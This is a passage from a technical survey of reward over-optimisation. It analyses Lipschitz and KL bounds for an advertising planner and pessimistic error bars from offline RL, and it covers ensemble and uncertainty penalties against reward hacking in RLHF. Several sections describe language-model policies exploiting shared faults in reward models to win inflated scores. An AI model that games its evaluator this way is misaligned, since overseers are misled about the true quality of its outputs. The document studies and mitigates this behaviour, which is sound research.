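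$$|L(\pi)-J(\pi)|\le\delta_D+(1+k)\sqrt T\,R_m\;\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\underbrace{W_1\big(\pi(\cdot\mid q^*),\pi(\cdot\mid q)\big)}_{\text{sensitivity to the target}}+\underbrace{W_1\big(\pi(\cdot\mid q),D(\cdot\mid q)\big)}_{\text{imitation error}}\Big].$$

The average is over the qualities in the logs. The proof applies the Wasserstein bound and then splits the distance between the logged plans and the new plans into two parts. The first is the distance from the logged plans to the planner's imitations of them, and the second is the distance from those imitations to the plans the planner writes for the higher target.

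Each leg needs its own limit. For sensitivity, Mou and colleagues require that the planner's output distribution move by at most $K_p$ per unit of target quality, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[W_1(\pi(\cdot\mid q^*),\pi(\cdot\mid q))\big]\le K_p\,\mathbb{E}_q[q^*-q]\le K_p\,(1+s)\,q_{\max}.$$

The bound on imitation error requires an average KL divergence of at most $\delta_K$. The spending shares in a plan are non-negative and add up to at most 1, so no two plans are more than $\sqrt2$ apart. The Wasserstein distance is therefore at most $\sqrt2$ times the total variation distance, and by Pinsker's inequality the imitation error is at most $\sqrt{\delta_K}$.

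This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty on a language model. It averages over the logged plans, so it grows when the planner makes those plans improbable, but it can stay small when the planner writes plans that nobody has logged. For example, a planner could imitate the logs 90% of the time and do anything otherwise, and its divergence would be at most 0.11. In the usual direction, a single plan outside the range of the logs could make the divergence infinite.

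### A regret bound that does not need the evaluator

The third theorem compares the trained planner with the planner $\pi^*$ that has the highest true performance. Let $\delta_M$ be the average KL divergence from the logged plans to the plans of $\pi^*$. Going from one planner to the other by way of the logged plans shows that the Wasserstein distance between them is at most

$$\Delta=K_p\,q^*+\sqrt{\delta_K}+\sqrt{\delta_M},$$

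and the theorem limits the regret to

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le2\delta_D+(1+2k)\sqrt T\,R_m\,\Delta.$$

The proof adds the gaps of the two planners to the difference between their scores. It bounds that difference by the distance between the planners and doesn't use the fact that training maximises the score, so the theorem holds for any planner that satisfies both limits, including one that only imitates.

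A shorter argument gives a smaller bound. True quality is itself Lipschitz, so the regret is at most $\sqrt T\,R_m\,\Delta$. This bound has no terms with $\delta_D$ or $k$ and does not depend on the evaluator. The regret theorem is correct, but it gives no reason to think that maximising the evaluator's score helps, so evidence for that has to come from experiments.

### Training with penalties and shared noise

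Mou and colleagues turn the limits into penalties. Writing $[x]_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0, the evaluator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\big[(\hat r(\tau)-r^*(\tau))^2\big]+\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1,\tau_2}\big[\,|\hat r(\tau_1)-\hat r(\tau_2)|-K_e\|\tau_1-\tau_2\|\,\big]_+.$$

The penalty applies only to pairs of plans whose scores differ by more than the limit $K_e$ allows. In the theory, $K_e$ is $\sqrt T\,R_m$, but the published algorithm sets it just above the steepest change in quality measured in the logs.

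The evaluator also receives a language model's summary of the advertiser's product and sales history, and it trains on which of two plans did better. Together, these two additions raised the share of live plan pairs that it ranks correctly from 62% to 75%. The 75% comes from cross-validation, in which the evaluator scores logged plans left out of its training. Mou and colleagues call these plans out-of-distribution, but they come from the same logs as the training data, so the test gives little evidence of how well the evaluator ranks plans that an optimiser has pushed towards high scores.

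The planner minimises

$$-L(\pi)-\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,q)\sim D}[\log\pi(\tau\mid q)]+\lambda_3\,\mathbb{E}_{q_1,q_2}\big[\hat W_1(q_1,q_2)-K_p|q_1-q_2|\big]_+.$$

The middle term rewards imitation and so controls the KL divergence. In the last term, $\hat W_1$ approximates the Wasserstein distance between the plans written for two targets.

Computing the exact Wasserstein distance between two sets of plans requires finding the pairing with the smallest average distance between paired plans, which takes too much computation to repeat throughout training. Any other pairing gives an upper bound on the distance. Mou and colleagues use synchronous coupling, which pairs plans generated from the same random noise. The planner draws each step's spending from a normal distribution by multiplying random noise by a standard deviation and adding a mean. At each step, both plans in a pair use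 the same noise value.

Suppose that, in a single step, two targets lead to mean spending of 0.020 and 0.030, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true Wasserstein distance is 0.010. With shared noise, every pair differs by exactly 0.010, whereas with independent noise the average difference is 0.113, nearly all of it from the noise. The penalty would then be large even for a planner that hardly reacts to the target. Over many steps, shared noise may no longer give the smallest average difference, because early differences change the later means. The average difference is still an upper bound on the true distance, so a planner that keeps it within the limit also keeps the true distance within the limit.

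A penalty does not guarantee that the limit holds. The planner's measured Lipschitz constant was 0.56, above its limit of 0.50. The evaluator's was 2.2, compared with 1.62 for true quality.

### Results on Taobao and in simulation

Mou and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested the system on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao with 6,000 advertisers over 19 days. Sales were 78.7 million, 3.0% higher than the 76.4 million with DiffBid, while advertising costs were 1.1% higher. The gains over three other bidding methods were between 3.1% and 3.4%. Among 4,000 advertisers absent from the training logs, sales were 3.2% higher than with DiffBid. The paper gives totals without error bars, so we can't tell how much these figures would vary between tests.

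Eight-day tests with 6,000 advertisers measured the effect of removing each constraint separately. The KL constraint raised sales by 1.1% and spending by 1.0%, so the return on each unit of spending barely changed. The Lipschitz constraint on the planner was a clearer improvement, raising sales by 1.8% and spending by 0.8%. Without either constraint, the planner sometimes produced plans that practitioners would reject at once, such as spending more than a tenth of the budget in a quarter of an hour, leaving over 40% of it for the last six hours, or leaving a tenth of it unspent.

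In an advertising simulator, the team varied the weight $\lambda_2$ on imitation. The last column is the theorem's limit on the imitation error.

| Weight on imitation | KL divergence $\delta_K$ | Sales | $\sqrt{\delta_K}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 548.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 563.8 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 571.3 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 574.2 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 573.9 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 570.7 | 0.62 |
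| 10 | 0.36 | 567.6 | 0.60 |
| Imitation only | 0.32 | 556.3 | 0.57 |

Without the KL term, maximising the evaluator's score gave worse results than not using the evaluator. With the KL term at its best setting, sales were 3.2% higher than with imitation. Sales rose and then fell as the planner moved away from the logs, much like the gold scores of Gao and colleagues. The theorem's limit is lowest for pure imitation and barely changes between weights of 0.1 and 1, although sales differ by 10 points, so the developers could not have used it to choose the best setting.

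### The bound with its own constants

Mou and colleagues report the constants in their gap theorem but never add them up. The following arithmetic is not theirs. The factor $(1+k)\sqrt T\,R_m$ is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of true quality and the evaluator, for which they measured 1.62 and 2.2. With a planner limit of 0.50 and a stretch of 5%, the sensitivity term is

$$(1.62+2.2)\times0.50\times1.05\,q_{\max}\approx2.0\,q_{\max}.$$

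The theorem therefore allows the planner's score to be wrong by twice the quality of the best plan in the logs. Quality cannot be negative, so a gap that large allows anything from a worthless plan to one far better than any in the logs. The bound is vacuous even before adding the other terms. The imitation term adds $3.82\times0.70\approx2.7$ units of quality at the best simulator setting.

Even the evaluator's error on known data is large compared with the improvement. On the live training logs, its average absolute error, divided by the budget, was 1.0. Advertisers earned a little over 5 for each unit they spent, so a 3% gain in quality is about 0.16, less than a sixth of that error. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel when the planner's score is an average over many plans, but the theorem uses absolute errors, so it doesn't account for this.

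Part of the bound's looseness is easy to remove. The average of $q^*-q$ over the logs is how far the target lies above the average logged plan, but the proof replaces it with $q^*$, as if every logged plan had a quality of zero. Keeping the exact average reduces the sensitivity term from $2.0\,q_{\max}$ to $1.05\,q_{\max}$ if the average logged plan is half as good as the best one, and to $0.48\,q_{\max}$ if it is 80% as good.

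That would make the bound informative, though still far too weak to confirm a 3% gain. Even if every logged plan were as good as the best one, the target would be 5% higher, and the term would be 0.10 times $q_{\max}$. A less sensitive planner would not solve the problem either. The logged plans change by 0.38 per unit of quality, so a planner limited to less than that could not imitate them. With a planner limited to 0.38 and an evaluator whose constant is zero, which would give every plan the same score, the term is $1.62\times0.38\times0.05=0.031$ times $q_{\max}$, which is no smaller than the gain.

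The constraints can help even though the bound is vacuous, because the bound describes the worst case, where the evaluator's error grows as fast as possible in exactly the direction the planner moves. In the live system, the penalties only had to keep the planner away from wasteful plans that the evaluator happened to overrate.

### Slopes measured from samples

Mou and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants of the evaluator and the planner from 8,000 sampled pairs. For a fixed function, this method can underestimate the constant but never overestimate it, because the constant is the steepest slope between any two points and a sample may miss it. For example, a score could be 0 on one part of the interval from 0 to 1, climb to 1 within a thousandth of the interval, and stay there. Its constant would be 1,000, but the steepest slope among 8,000 random pairs would typically be around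 100. Steep regions are easier to miss in plans, which have 96 dimensions, and an optimiser looks for those regions. Proving an upper limit for a network requires other methods.

The Lipschitz constant of 1.62 for true quality also looks too low. By the paper's definition, a plan that spends nothing has a quality of 0. At a return of 5, a plan that spends the whole budget evenly has a quality of 5. The distance between these plans is $1/\sqrt{96}\approx0.10$, so quality changes by about 49 per unit of distance. Perhaps the team rescaled quality before measuring it, or perhaps the logs contain only plans that spend nearly everything. In the second case, 1.62 would not apply to plans that leave much of the budget unspent, which was one of the unconstrained planner's faults. With 49 in place of 1.62, the sensitivity term would be more than 25 times $q_{\max}$.

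### Plans from different days

The smoothness theorem compares two plans that face the same auctions, but the logs contain no such pairs. Mou and colleagues explain that a single bidding policy produced the logs, that each advertiser contributes one plan per day, and that an advertiser's plans differ only because of chance events such as changes in traffic. If an advertiser spends the same amounts on two days but sells more on the second, the plans are zero distance apart but differ in quality, so no Lipschitz constant fits. Such differences also affect the measured 1.62 and could raise or lower it.

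One could define a plan's quality as its average over many days. An average of functions that share a Lipschitz constant has that constant too, so the theorem still holds, and traffic becomes noise in the training labels. But traffic influences the plans as well as the sales. If busy evenings raise both evening spending and sales, the evaluator may learn to score evening spending highly, even for evenings when few people are shopping. Smoothness does not prevent this mistake. In a simulator test with logs from nine different policies, where some of the variation in plans came from differences between the policies rather than from traffic, AIGB-Pearl had 4.9% more sales than DiffBid, with 4.2% more spending.

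Later work on automated bidding treats traffic separately. *TUGB* (2026) notes that auction records are more random than text, and argues that bidding systems need safeguards against unreliable plans. *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how unusual a plan is using only features the bidder controls, such as past bids and the remaining budget. When traffic was included as well, the resulting bidder's score on a public benchmark fell from 103.4 to 94.7.

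Their paper also tests a planner given targets above the returns in its training data. They trained it on plans from the 10th to the 30th percentile of returns, then compared the direction in which a higher target moved its plans with the direction favoured by a planner trained on all the data. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 when they match and 0 when they are unrelated, fell to 0.11 for plans with higher returns than the training data. A Lipschitz limit keeps a planner's plans from changing much when its target rises, but the change may still be in a useless direction. In AIGB-Pearl, the evaluator has to supply the direction, and the limit only reduces the harm when that direction is wrong.

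### Source critics in offline design

Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, limit the Wasserstein distance itself when they optimise molecules, DNA sequences and robot shapes against a fixed evaluator. Their method uses a second formula for the distance:

$$W_1(\pi_{\text{ref}},\pi)=\max_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[c(y)],$$

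where $c$ ranges over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They train a network, the source critic, to give high values to designs from the data and low values to the optimiser's proposals. The optimiser then maximises the evaluator's score minus a penalty for designs that the critic rates below the average training design. The strength of the penalty changes during the search.

This method applies the smoothness limit to the critic but not to the evaluator, so $\hat K$ is unknown and the penalty does not give a numerical bound on the gap. The measured distance is also approximate. Holding all the critic's weights between −0.01 and 0.01 bounds its Lipschitz constant but leaves the constant's value unknown, and the trained critic may miss the largest difference between the two sets of designs.

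The penalty still helped. When each of 16 methods could submit one design for each of eight tasks, Bayesian optimisation had an average rank of 3.8 with the critic, compared with 8.8 without it. RoMA, an older method that smooths the evaluator around the training designs, had an average rank of 9.4. This suggests a smooth evaluator is not enough without a limit on how far the optimiser goes, though RoMA also differs in other ways.

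One task asked for molecules that repel water and contain few rings. Only 2.7% of the training molecules had two or more carbon rings, and the evaluator's root mean squared error was 25.5 on those, compared with 4.6 on all the training molecules. The optimiser's top candidate without the critic had two rings and a poor true score, while its top candidate with the critic was a long chain without rings that scored 22.1, twice the score of the best molecule in the data. The penalty mattered less when the team could test 128 designs and keep the best. On this task, the unconstrained optimiser then scored slightly higher, at 135 against 122.

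*Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (Yao, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) applies a source critic to medical treatments that a language model proposes. It adds a second constraint that favours treatments the language model proposes consistently, and reports an average rank of 1.2 on five tasks in a comparison with ten other methods. The critic receives only the treatments, which protects the privacy of earlier patients but prevents it from detecting that a new patient differs from everyone in the evaluator's training data. The evaluator's prediction for such a patient may be far off even when the treatment is close to the training data.

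The Lipschitz argument also works for one output at a time. If the evaluator is accurate on the data, subtracting $(\hat K+K^*)$ times the distance to the nearest known case from an output's score gives a lower limit on its true value. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, uses this idea to train robots, with a penalty that grows with the average distance to the ten nearest recorded cases. Over five runs, the average score of a hopping robot rose from 80 to 99, while those of a running and a walking robot changed by less than the variation between runs. However, the method computes penalties in advance and only for recorded actions, so it makes isolated records less attractive but never directly penalises an action outside the data. The size of the penalty is also tuned, not set from a measured Lipschitz constant, so the method does not guarantee the lower limit.

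### No agreed distance for text

Spending plans are lists of numbers, and the distance between them can be measured in money, but text has no equivalent. "Take these tablets with alcohol" and "Never take these tablets with alcohol" differ by one word, and a patient who follows the wrong one may be harmed. If distance is the number of changed words, true value can go from best to worst in a single step, and $K^*$ is as large as it can be. Two paraphrases of the same advice can also be far apart by this measure, since they may share no words.

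If the distance between any two different texts is set to 1, however similar they are, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance and the Lipschitz constant of the error is at most the largest error. The Lipschitz bound then reduces to the earlier total variation bound. It improves on that bound only when outputs that are close under the chosen distance have similar true values.

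Developers can also measure distance in a network's internal representation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) detects reward hacking by looking for outliers in the reward model's compressed representation of answers. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the bulk of the data relative to the usual spread. Outliers can be a useful warning sign, but a bound would also require that true value not change quickly in the same representation. If the reward model has learned to ignore a detail that people care about, a correct answer and a dangerous one may have almost identical representations.

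Smoothness in a language model's parameters is easier to define, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) encourages it by penalising large gradients during training, so that small changes to the trained model's parameters change the training loss only slightly. The Lipschitz bound relies on a different property, a limit on how much the evaluator's error can change from one text to another.

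## Subtracting an error bar: pessimistic evaluation

Pessimism means optimising the evaluator's score minus an error bar. If the bar is never smaller than the evaluator's error, the resulting policy's true performance falls short of a rival policy's by at most twice the rival's average error bar, however far the resulting policy has moved from the reference distribution. The guarantee doesn't require a measure of distance between policies or outputs, so it also applies to text. Finding a valid error bar is difficult, though. Methods for language models often estimate one from disagreement among several evaluators, which misses any mistake they all share.

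### The guarantee in three lines

Let $u(y)$ be the error bar for output $y$, and suppose it is valid, meaning that $|\hat r(y)-r^*(y)|\le u(y)$ for every output. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest average of $\hat r-u$, and let $\pi^*$ be any rival. Then

$$\begin{aligned}J(\hat\pi)&\ge\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-u]\\&\ge\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\hat r-u]\\&\ge\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*-2u]=J(\pi^*)-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u].\end{aligned}$$

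The first line holds because $\hat r-u$ never exceeds $r^*$, the second because $\hat\pi$ maximises the expected value of $\hat r-u$, and the third because $\hat r$ is at least $r^*-u$. The regret is therefore at most $2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u]$.

A policy that maximises the plain score has a regret of at most $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[u]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u]$. Over-optimisation can make the first term large. Pessimism replaces it with a second copy of the rival's term, which the optimiser can't affect, so the bound becomes $2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u]$. The evaluator must still be accurate on the rival's outputs, as in the earlier regret bounds.

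In the example with ordinary, good and flawed answers, suppose the error bar is 0.05 for the first two kinds and 1 for the flawed kind. The pessimistic scores are then 0.45, 0.75 and 0. Training on these scores with a KL penalty at $\beta=20$ gives a true performance of 0.798, compared with 0.278 for the plain scores at the same $\beta$.

The chi-squared penalty of Huang, Zhan and colleagues works similarly, but with one error bar for the whole policy instead of one for each output. Developers can also use pessimistic scores to choose among finished samples, without any training.

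### Rare outputs that are well tested

A limit on divergence treats all rare outputs alike, even those that people have tested thoroughly. Suppose a dataset has a million rated answers, of which 1,000 belong to an unusual type. A policy that gives only that type has a coverage of 1,000 and a KL divergence of 6.9, so a strict limit would rule it out. But if single ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 1,000 ratings has a standard error of 0.016. An error bar of two standard errors is then 0.03, and a pessimistic optimiser can choose this type whenever its average rating is clearly the highest. A type with only four ratings would have an error bar of 0.5.

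Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) use the same kind of estimate in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* to explain why pessimism is necessary in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from recorded experience without new trials. The optimizer's curse is especially harmful there because the records often contain far fewer trials of some options than of others.

Suppose one option is worth 0.5 and the records contain 400 trials of it. A hundred other options are worth 0 and have one trial each, and every trial has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the hundred single trials averages 2.5, so choosing by the estimates almost always selects a worthless option. Suppose we instead subtract 3.5 standard errors from each estimate, which is enough for all 101 error bars to hold at once with over 95% probability. The good option's pessimistic score averages $0.5-0.175=0.325$.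 A worthless option can beat that only if its single trial came out above about 3.8, and the chance that any of the hundred did so is less than 1%.

For a task with $H$ steps, Jin and colleagues estimate the value of each action at each step, working backwards from the end and subtracting an error bar $u_h$ every time. If all the bars are valid, then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u_h],$$

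where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The theorem does not require the data to cover every situation, or the new policy to resemble the one that collected the data. When rewards and transitions are linear in a known set of features, the paper constructs valid error bars explicitly. With $n$ recordings that cover the best policy well, the regret then shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. No method can do better in the worst case, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

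### A penalty for an unreliable simulator

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, applied pessimism to a learned simulator. The simulator predicts the next situation and the reward from the current situation $s$ and an action $a$, so it can evaluate a policy without real trials. Its predictions become unreliable in situations that the data lack. The policy therefore trains inside the simulator on a reduced reward,

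$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ bounds the simulator's error for that situation and action. With a valid $u$ and a large enough $\lambda$, a policy's total reduced reward in the simulator is a lower limit on what it would earn in reality. The three-line argument then bounds its regret by $2\lambda$ times the total error bar along the rival's simulated path.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the proof needs a $\lambda$ of 99 if $u$ is the total variation distance between the predicted and real next situations. If the simulator put 1% of the probability in the wrong place, the penalty would be 0.99 per step, nearly as large as the maximum reward. Yu and colleagues therefore tune $\lambda$ by hand. They also estimate $u$ by training several networks, each of which predicts the next situation as a normal distribution, and taking the largest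 predicted standard deviation. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

MOPO did best on tasks that require new behaviour. In one, the team took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and used them to train a policy to jump as high as possible while running. The best recorded episode would have scored 1,809 on the new task. MOPO scored 4,017, while the same method without the penalty scored 2,971 and varied much more between runs. The best method that stays near the recorded behaviour scored 1,070.

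MOPO did much worse on some of the standard benchmarks. One dataset for a hopping robot combined recordings from a fully trained policy with recordings from a weaker one. On a scale where an expert scores 100, plain imitation scored 112, the simulator without a penalty 56, and MOPO 24. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to match expert behaviour contained in its data. The theorem rules out such a large loss if the error bar is valid everywhere, it is small along the expert's path, and training finds the policy with the highest penalised reward. At least one of these conditions must have failed. Later work still uses the penalty, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes it in a framework that combines several such methods.

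### Training the evaluator to give lower scores

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, build pessimism into the evaluator itself. During training, they repeatedly run an optimiser against the current evaluator, taking 50 steps uphill from designs in the data. They then train the evaluator to give the resulting designs lower scores and the original designs higher ones. With $D$ for the distribution of the data, $\mu$ for that of the optimised designs and $\alpha$ for the strength of the adjustment, the evaluator minimises

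$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]+\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_D[\hat r]\big).$$

This formula contains no explicit error bar, but a short calculation shows what it subtracts. Take a finite list of designs, hold $\mu$ fixed, and set the derivative with respect to each score to zero:

$$\hat r(y)=r^*(y)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(y)}{D(y)}-1\right).$$

The evaluator subtracts $\alpha$ times the coverage ratio minus one. Averaged over the optimised designs, the subtraction is $\alpha$ times their chi-squared divergence from the data, so the method resembles a chi-squared penalty. Designs rarer among the optimised ones than in the data receive a bonus of up to $\alpha$. The calculation does not hold exactly for a neural network, because it can't set each score separately. For designs absent from the data, the formula has no finite solution, and the reduction depends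 on the network and how long it trains.

Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, the trained evaluator doesn't overrate designs close to the data. Their final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training has lowered the scores. The method was the best on four of seven design tasks, which included biological sequences and superconducting materials. Its overall performance was 1.16 times that of the best earlier method. Too small a value of $\alpha$ leaves some designs overrated, and too large a value keeps the search from leaving the data.

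### Ensembles of reward models

For language models, developers often get an error bar from an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately for the same purpose. One method uses the lowest score that any member gives an answer. Another subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average score. If three reward models score an answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the first method gives it 0.3, and the second gives it somewhat less than the average of 0.7. With either method, an answer that only some members overrate therefore earns less reward during optimisation.

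*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reviews the evidence for this approach. Thomas Coste and colleagues found that combining an ensemble's scores conservatively can greatly reduce over-optimisation, particularly when the training labels are noisy. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models which agree on their training distribution can give very different scores once the policy has moved away from it. A useful error bar requires this disagreement. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training. But even the separately pretrained members shared some faults, which policies exploited.

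### An error bar from the last layer

Keeping several large reward models in memory is expensive. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate the error bar from a single one. A reward model turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers $e(y)$, called an embedding, and its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. The error bar is

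$$u(y)=b\sqrt{e(y)^\top M^{-1}e(y)},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i e(y_i)e(y_i)^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the answers in the reward model's training data, $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $M$ invertible, and $b$ sets the overall width. Jin and colleagues use the same formula in the linear case. The bar is small when the training data contain many answers with similar embeddings. With $\lambda=1$ and embeddings of length 1, a direction that 10,000 training answers share has an error bar of about $b/100$, and a direction that none of them has gets the full $b$.

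The proof that this bar is valid assumes an infinitely wide network, and even then it leaves an unknown constant error. The bar also depends on the embedding, so if a fault in an answer doesn't affect the embedding, it doesn't widen the bar.

The training method, AdvPO, does not subtract $u(y)$ from each answer's score. It looks for the single set of last-layer weights, among those consistent with the data, that gives the whole policy the lowest average score relative to a set of reference answers. The penalty is then

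$$b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g},$$

where $g$ is the difference between the average embedding of the policy's answers and that of the reference answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is less pessimistic than a separate penalty for each answer. For instance, suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, and their embeddings are exact opposites. Any mistake in the weights that overrates one of them must underrate the other by the same amount, so the policy's average score is safe even if both error bars are wide.

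The team trained 7-billion-parameter models on dialogue and on summarising posts, and compared their answers using GPT-4 and human labelling. AdvPO's summaries won 75% of comparisons and lost 18% against those from PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this kind of training. In dialogue, AdvPO won 31%, lost 20% and tied the rest. Against a penalised ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, it won 77% and lost 20% on summaries, and won 43% and lost 31% in dialogue.

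Part of the improvement came from the reference answers. When PPO used them too, AdvPO's lead on summaries shrank from 57 percentage points to 16. AdvPO also beat a version of PPO that subtracted the same error bar from each answer's score, but that version didn't use reference answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the less pessimistic penalty contributed.

### Lowering the value of unfamiliar tokens

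Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, use a simpler rule that treats each token as either familiar or unfamiliar. Let $s$ be a prompt with the tokens written so far, $a$ the next token, and $D(a\mid s)$ the probability of that token in the reward model's training data. Reinforcement learning estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the score that the policy can expect after writing $a$. Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) changes this estimate to

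$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(s',a')]&\text{if }D(a\mid s)>0,\\Q_{\min}&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is $s$ followed by $a$, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. Training then discourages unfamiliar tokens. To estimate $D$, the reward model keeps the part of the original language model that predicts the next token. In practice, a token counts as unfamiliar if its estimated probability is below 0.0001.

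Dai and colleagues prove that the rule leaves values unchanged for policies that use only familiar tokens. They also prove that an idealised version of the training steadily improves the policy until it has the highest evaluator score among those policies. In effect, the method uses an error bar of zero for answers made only of familiar tokens and the largest possible error bar for all others.

To test whether familiarity predicts accuracy, the team collected answers from three ordinary PPO runs and paired each with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. They then measured how often the reward model and a larger "gold" model preferred the same answer. For answers made only of familiar tokens, the two models agreed 76%, 72% and 75% of the time in the three runs, compared with 58%, 62% and 59% for answers with at least one unfamiliar token. The rule identifies answers that the reward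 model often misjudges. But the reward model was also wrong on about a quarter of the familiar pairs, so an error bar of zero is not valid for them.

An answer can also be very unusual as a whole without containing any unfamiliar tokens. If each of 100 tokens has a probability just above the threshold of 0.0001, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-400}$ under the training data. BSPO does not penalise this answer, although its coverage ratio could be extremely large.

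In the main experiment, a gold model with 8 billion parameters labelled 30,000 comparisons, on which the team trained reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They then trained the language model Alpaca-7B against each reward model. BSPO's gold score kept rising with all three reward models and ended higher than those of plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, a method that caps the proxy score, and two pessimistic ensembles of four reward models. Most of these alternatives over-optimised. BSPO also kept improving at KL divergences larger than those at which KL-penalised runs had begun to decline, as one would expect if some distant answers are safe.

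A second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained directly on a public preference dataset, and GPT-4o compared the resulting policies. The ensemble in the table gives each answer the lowest score that any of its members assigns. Elo is a rating computed from all the comparisons, and the starting model had an Elo of 1,178.

| Method | Wins against the starting model, step 79 | Wins against the starting model, step 158 | Elo, step 79 | Elo, step 158 |
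|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% | 1,182 | 1,164 |
| Pessimistic ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% | 1,202 | 1,195 |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% | 1,225 | 1,254 |

The proxy score rose throughout for all three methods, but only BSPO's policy was better at step 158 than at step 79. The team reports no error bars for these figures. BSPO worked well with familiarity thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001, but improved more slowly at 0.0000001 and 0.001. The team leaves open what happens when a prompt is unlike anything in the reward data, in which case there may be no familiar answer.

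### Errors that all judges share

Afrin and Shihab analyse what an ensemble can and cannot reveal about its own errors. Suppose judge $j$ makes the error $e_j=c+d_j$ on an answer, where $c$ is common to all $J$ judges and the individual parts $d_j$ are independent of $c$ and of each other. Let $\bar e$ be the error of the judges' average score. Measure their disagreement by the mean squared distance of their scores from that average. Then

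$$\text{Var}(\bar e)=\text{Var}(c)+\frac{\text{Var}(d)}J,\qquad\mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}J\,\text{Var}(d).$$

Averaging reduces only the individual errors, and disagreement measures only those errors. The common error $c$ remains in the average but does not affect disagreement.

If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $J$ judges is as accurate as the average of

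$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac J{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.67 independent judges, and no number of such judges can count as more than 2.

An error bar that ignores the correlation is far too narrow. In the same example with $\sigma=1$, a developer who treated the five judges as independent would use the spread of their scores to estimate a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.5/5}=0.32$ for their average. The true standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.6}=0.77$. If the errors are normal, a bar of two estimated standard errors would cover the true value for about 59% of answers instead of 95%, even before an optimiser starts searching for answers the bar fails to cover.

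No calculation on the judges' scores can reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives long answers an extra 0.2. Long answers may really be better by 0.2, or the judges may all be biased towards length. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as human checks or a program that verifies answers.

Search then tends to select candidates whose remaining error inflates their scores. Suppose best-of-$K$ sampling picks the candidate with the highest average score, and the errors of that average have mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. The earlier bound for normal errors, $\sqrt{2v\,D_{\text{KL}}}$, also applies, and the divergence of best-of-$K$ is at most $\log K$. The selected candidate's score therefore overstates its true value by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average.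 Its expected regret relative to the candidate with the highest true value is at most twice that bound.

With one judge, $v=1$ and $K=1{,}000$, the bound on the overstatement is 3.7. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 reduce $v$ to 0.6 and the bound to 2.9. Infinitely many such judges would reduce the bound only to 2.6, whereas five independent judges would reduce it to 1.7.

### Audits of real judges

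Afrin and Shihab measured these effects using reward models from three families as judges. For each of 200 test prompts, they drew 32 answers from each of two small language models, and they used a separate reward model from a fourth family as the standard of quality. A panel of four judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. With answers from one of the language models, going from one judge to four reduced the winner's overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 on a standardised scale, but its regret only from 1.80 to 1.62. Results with the other model were similar.

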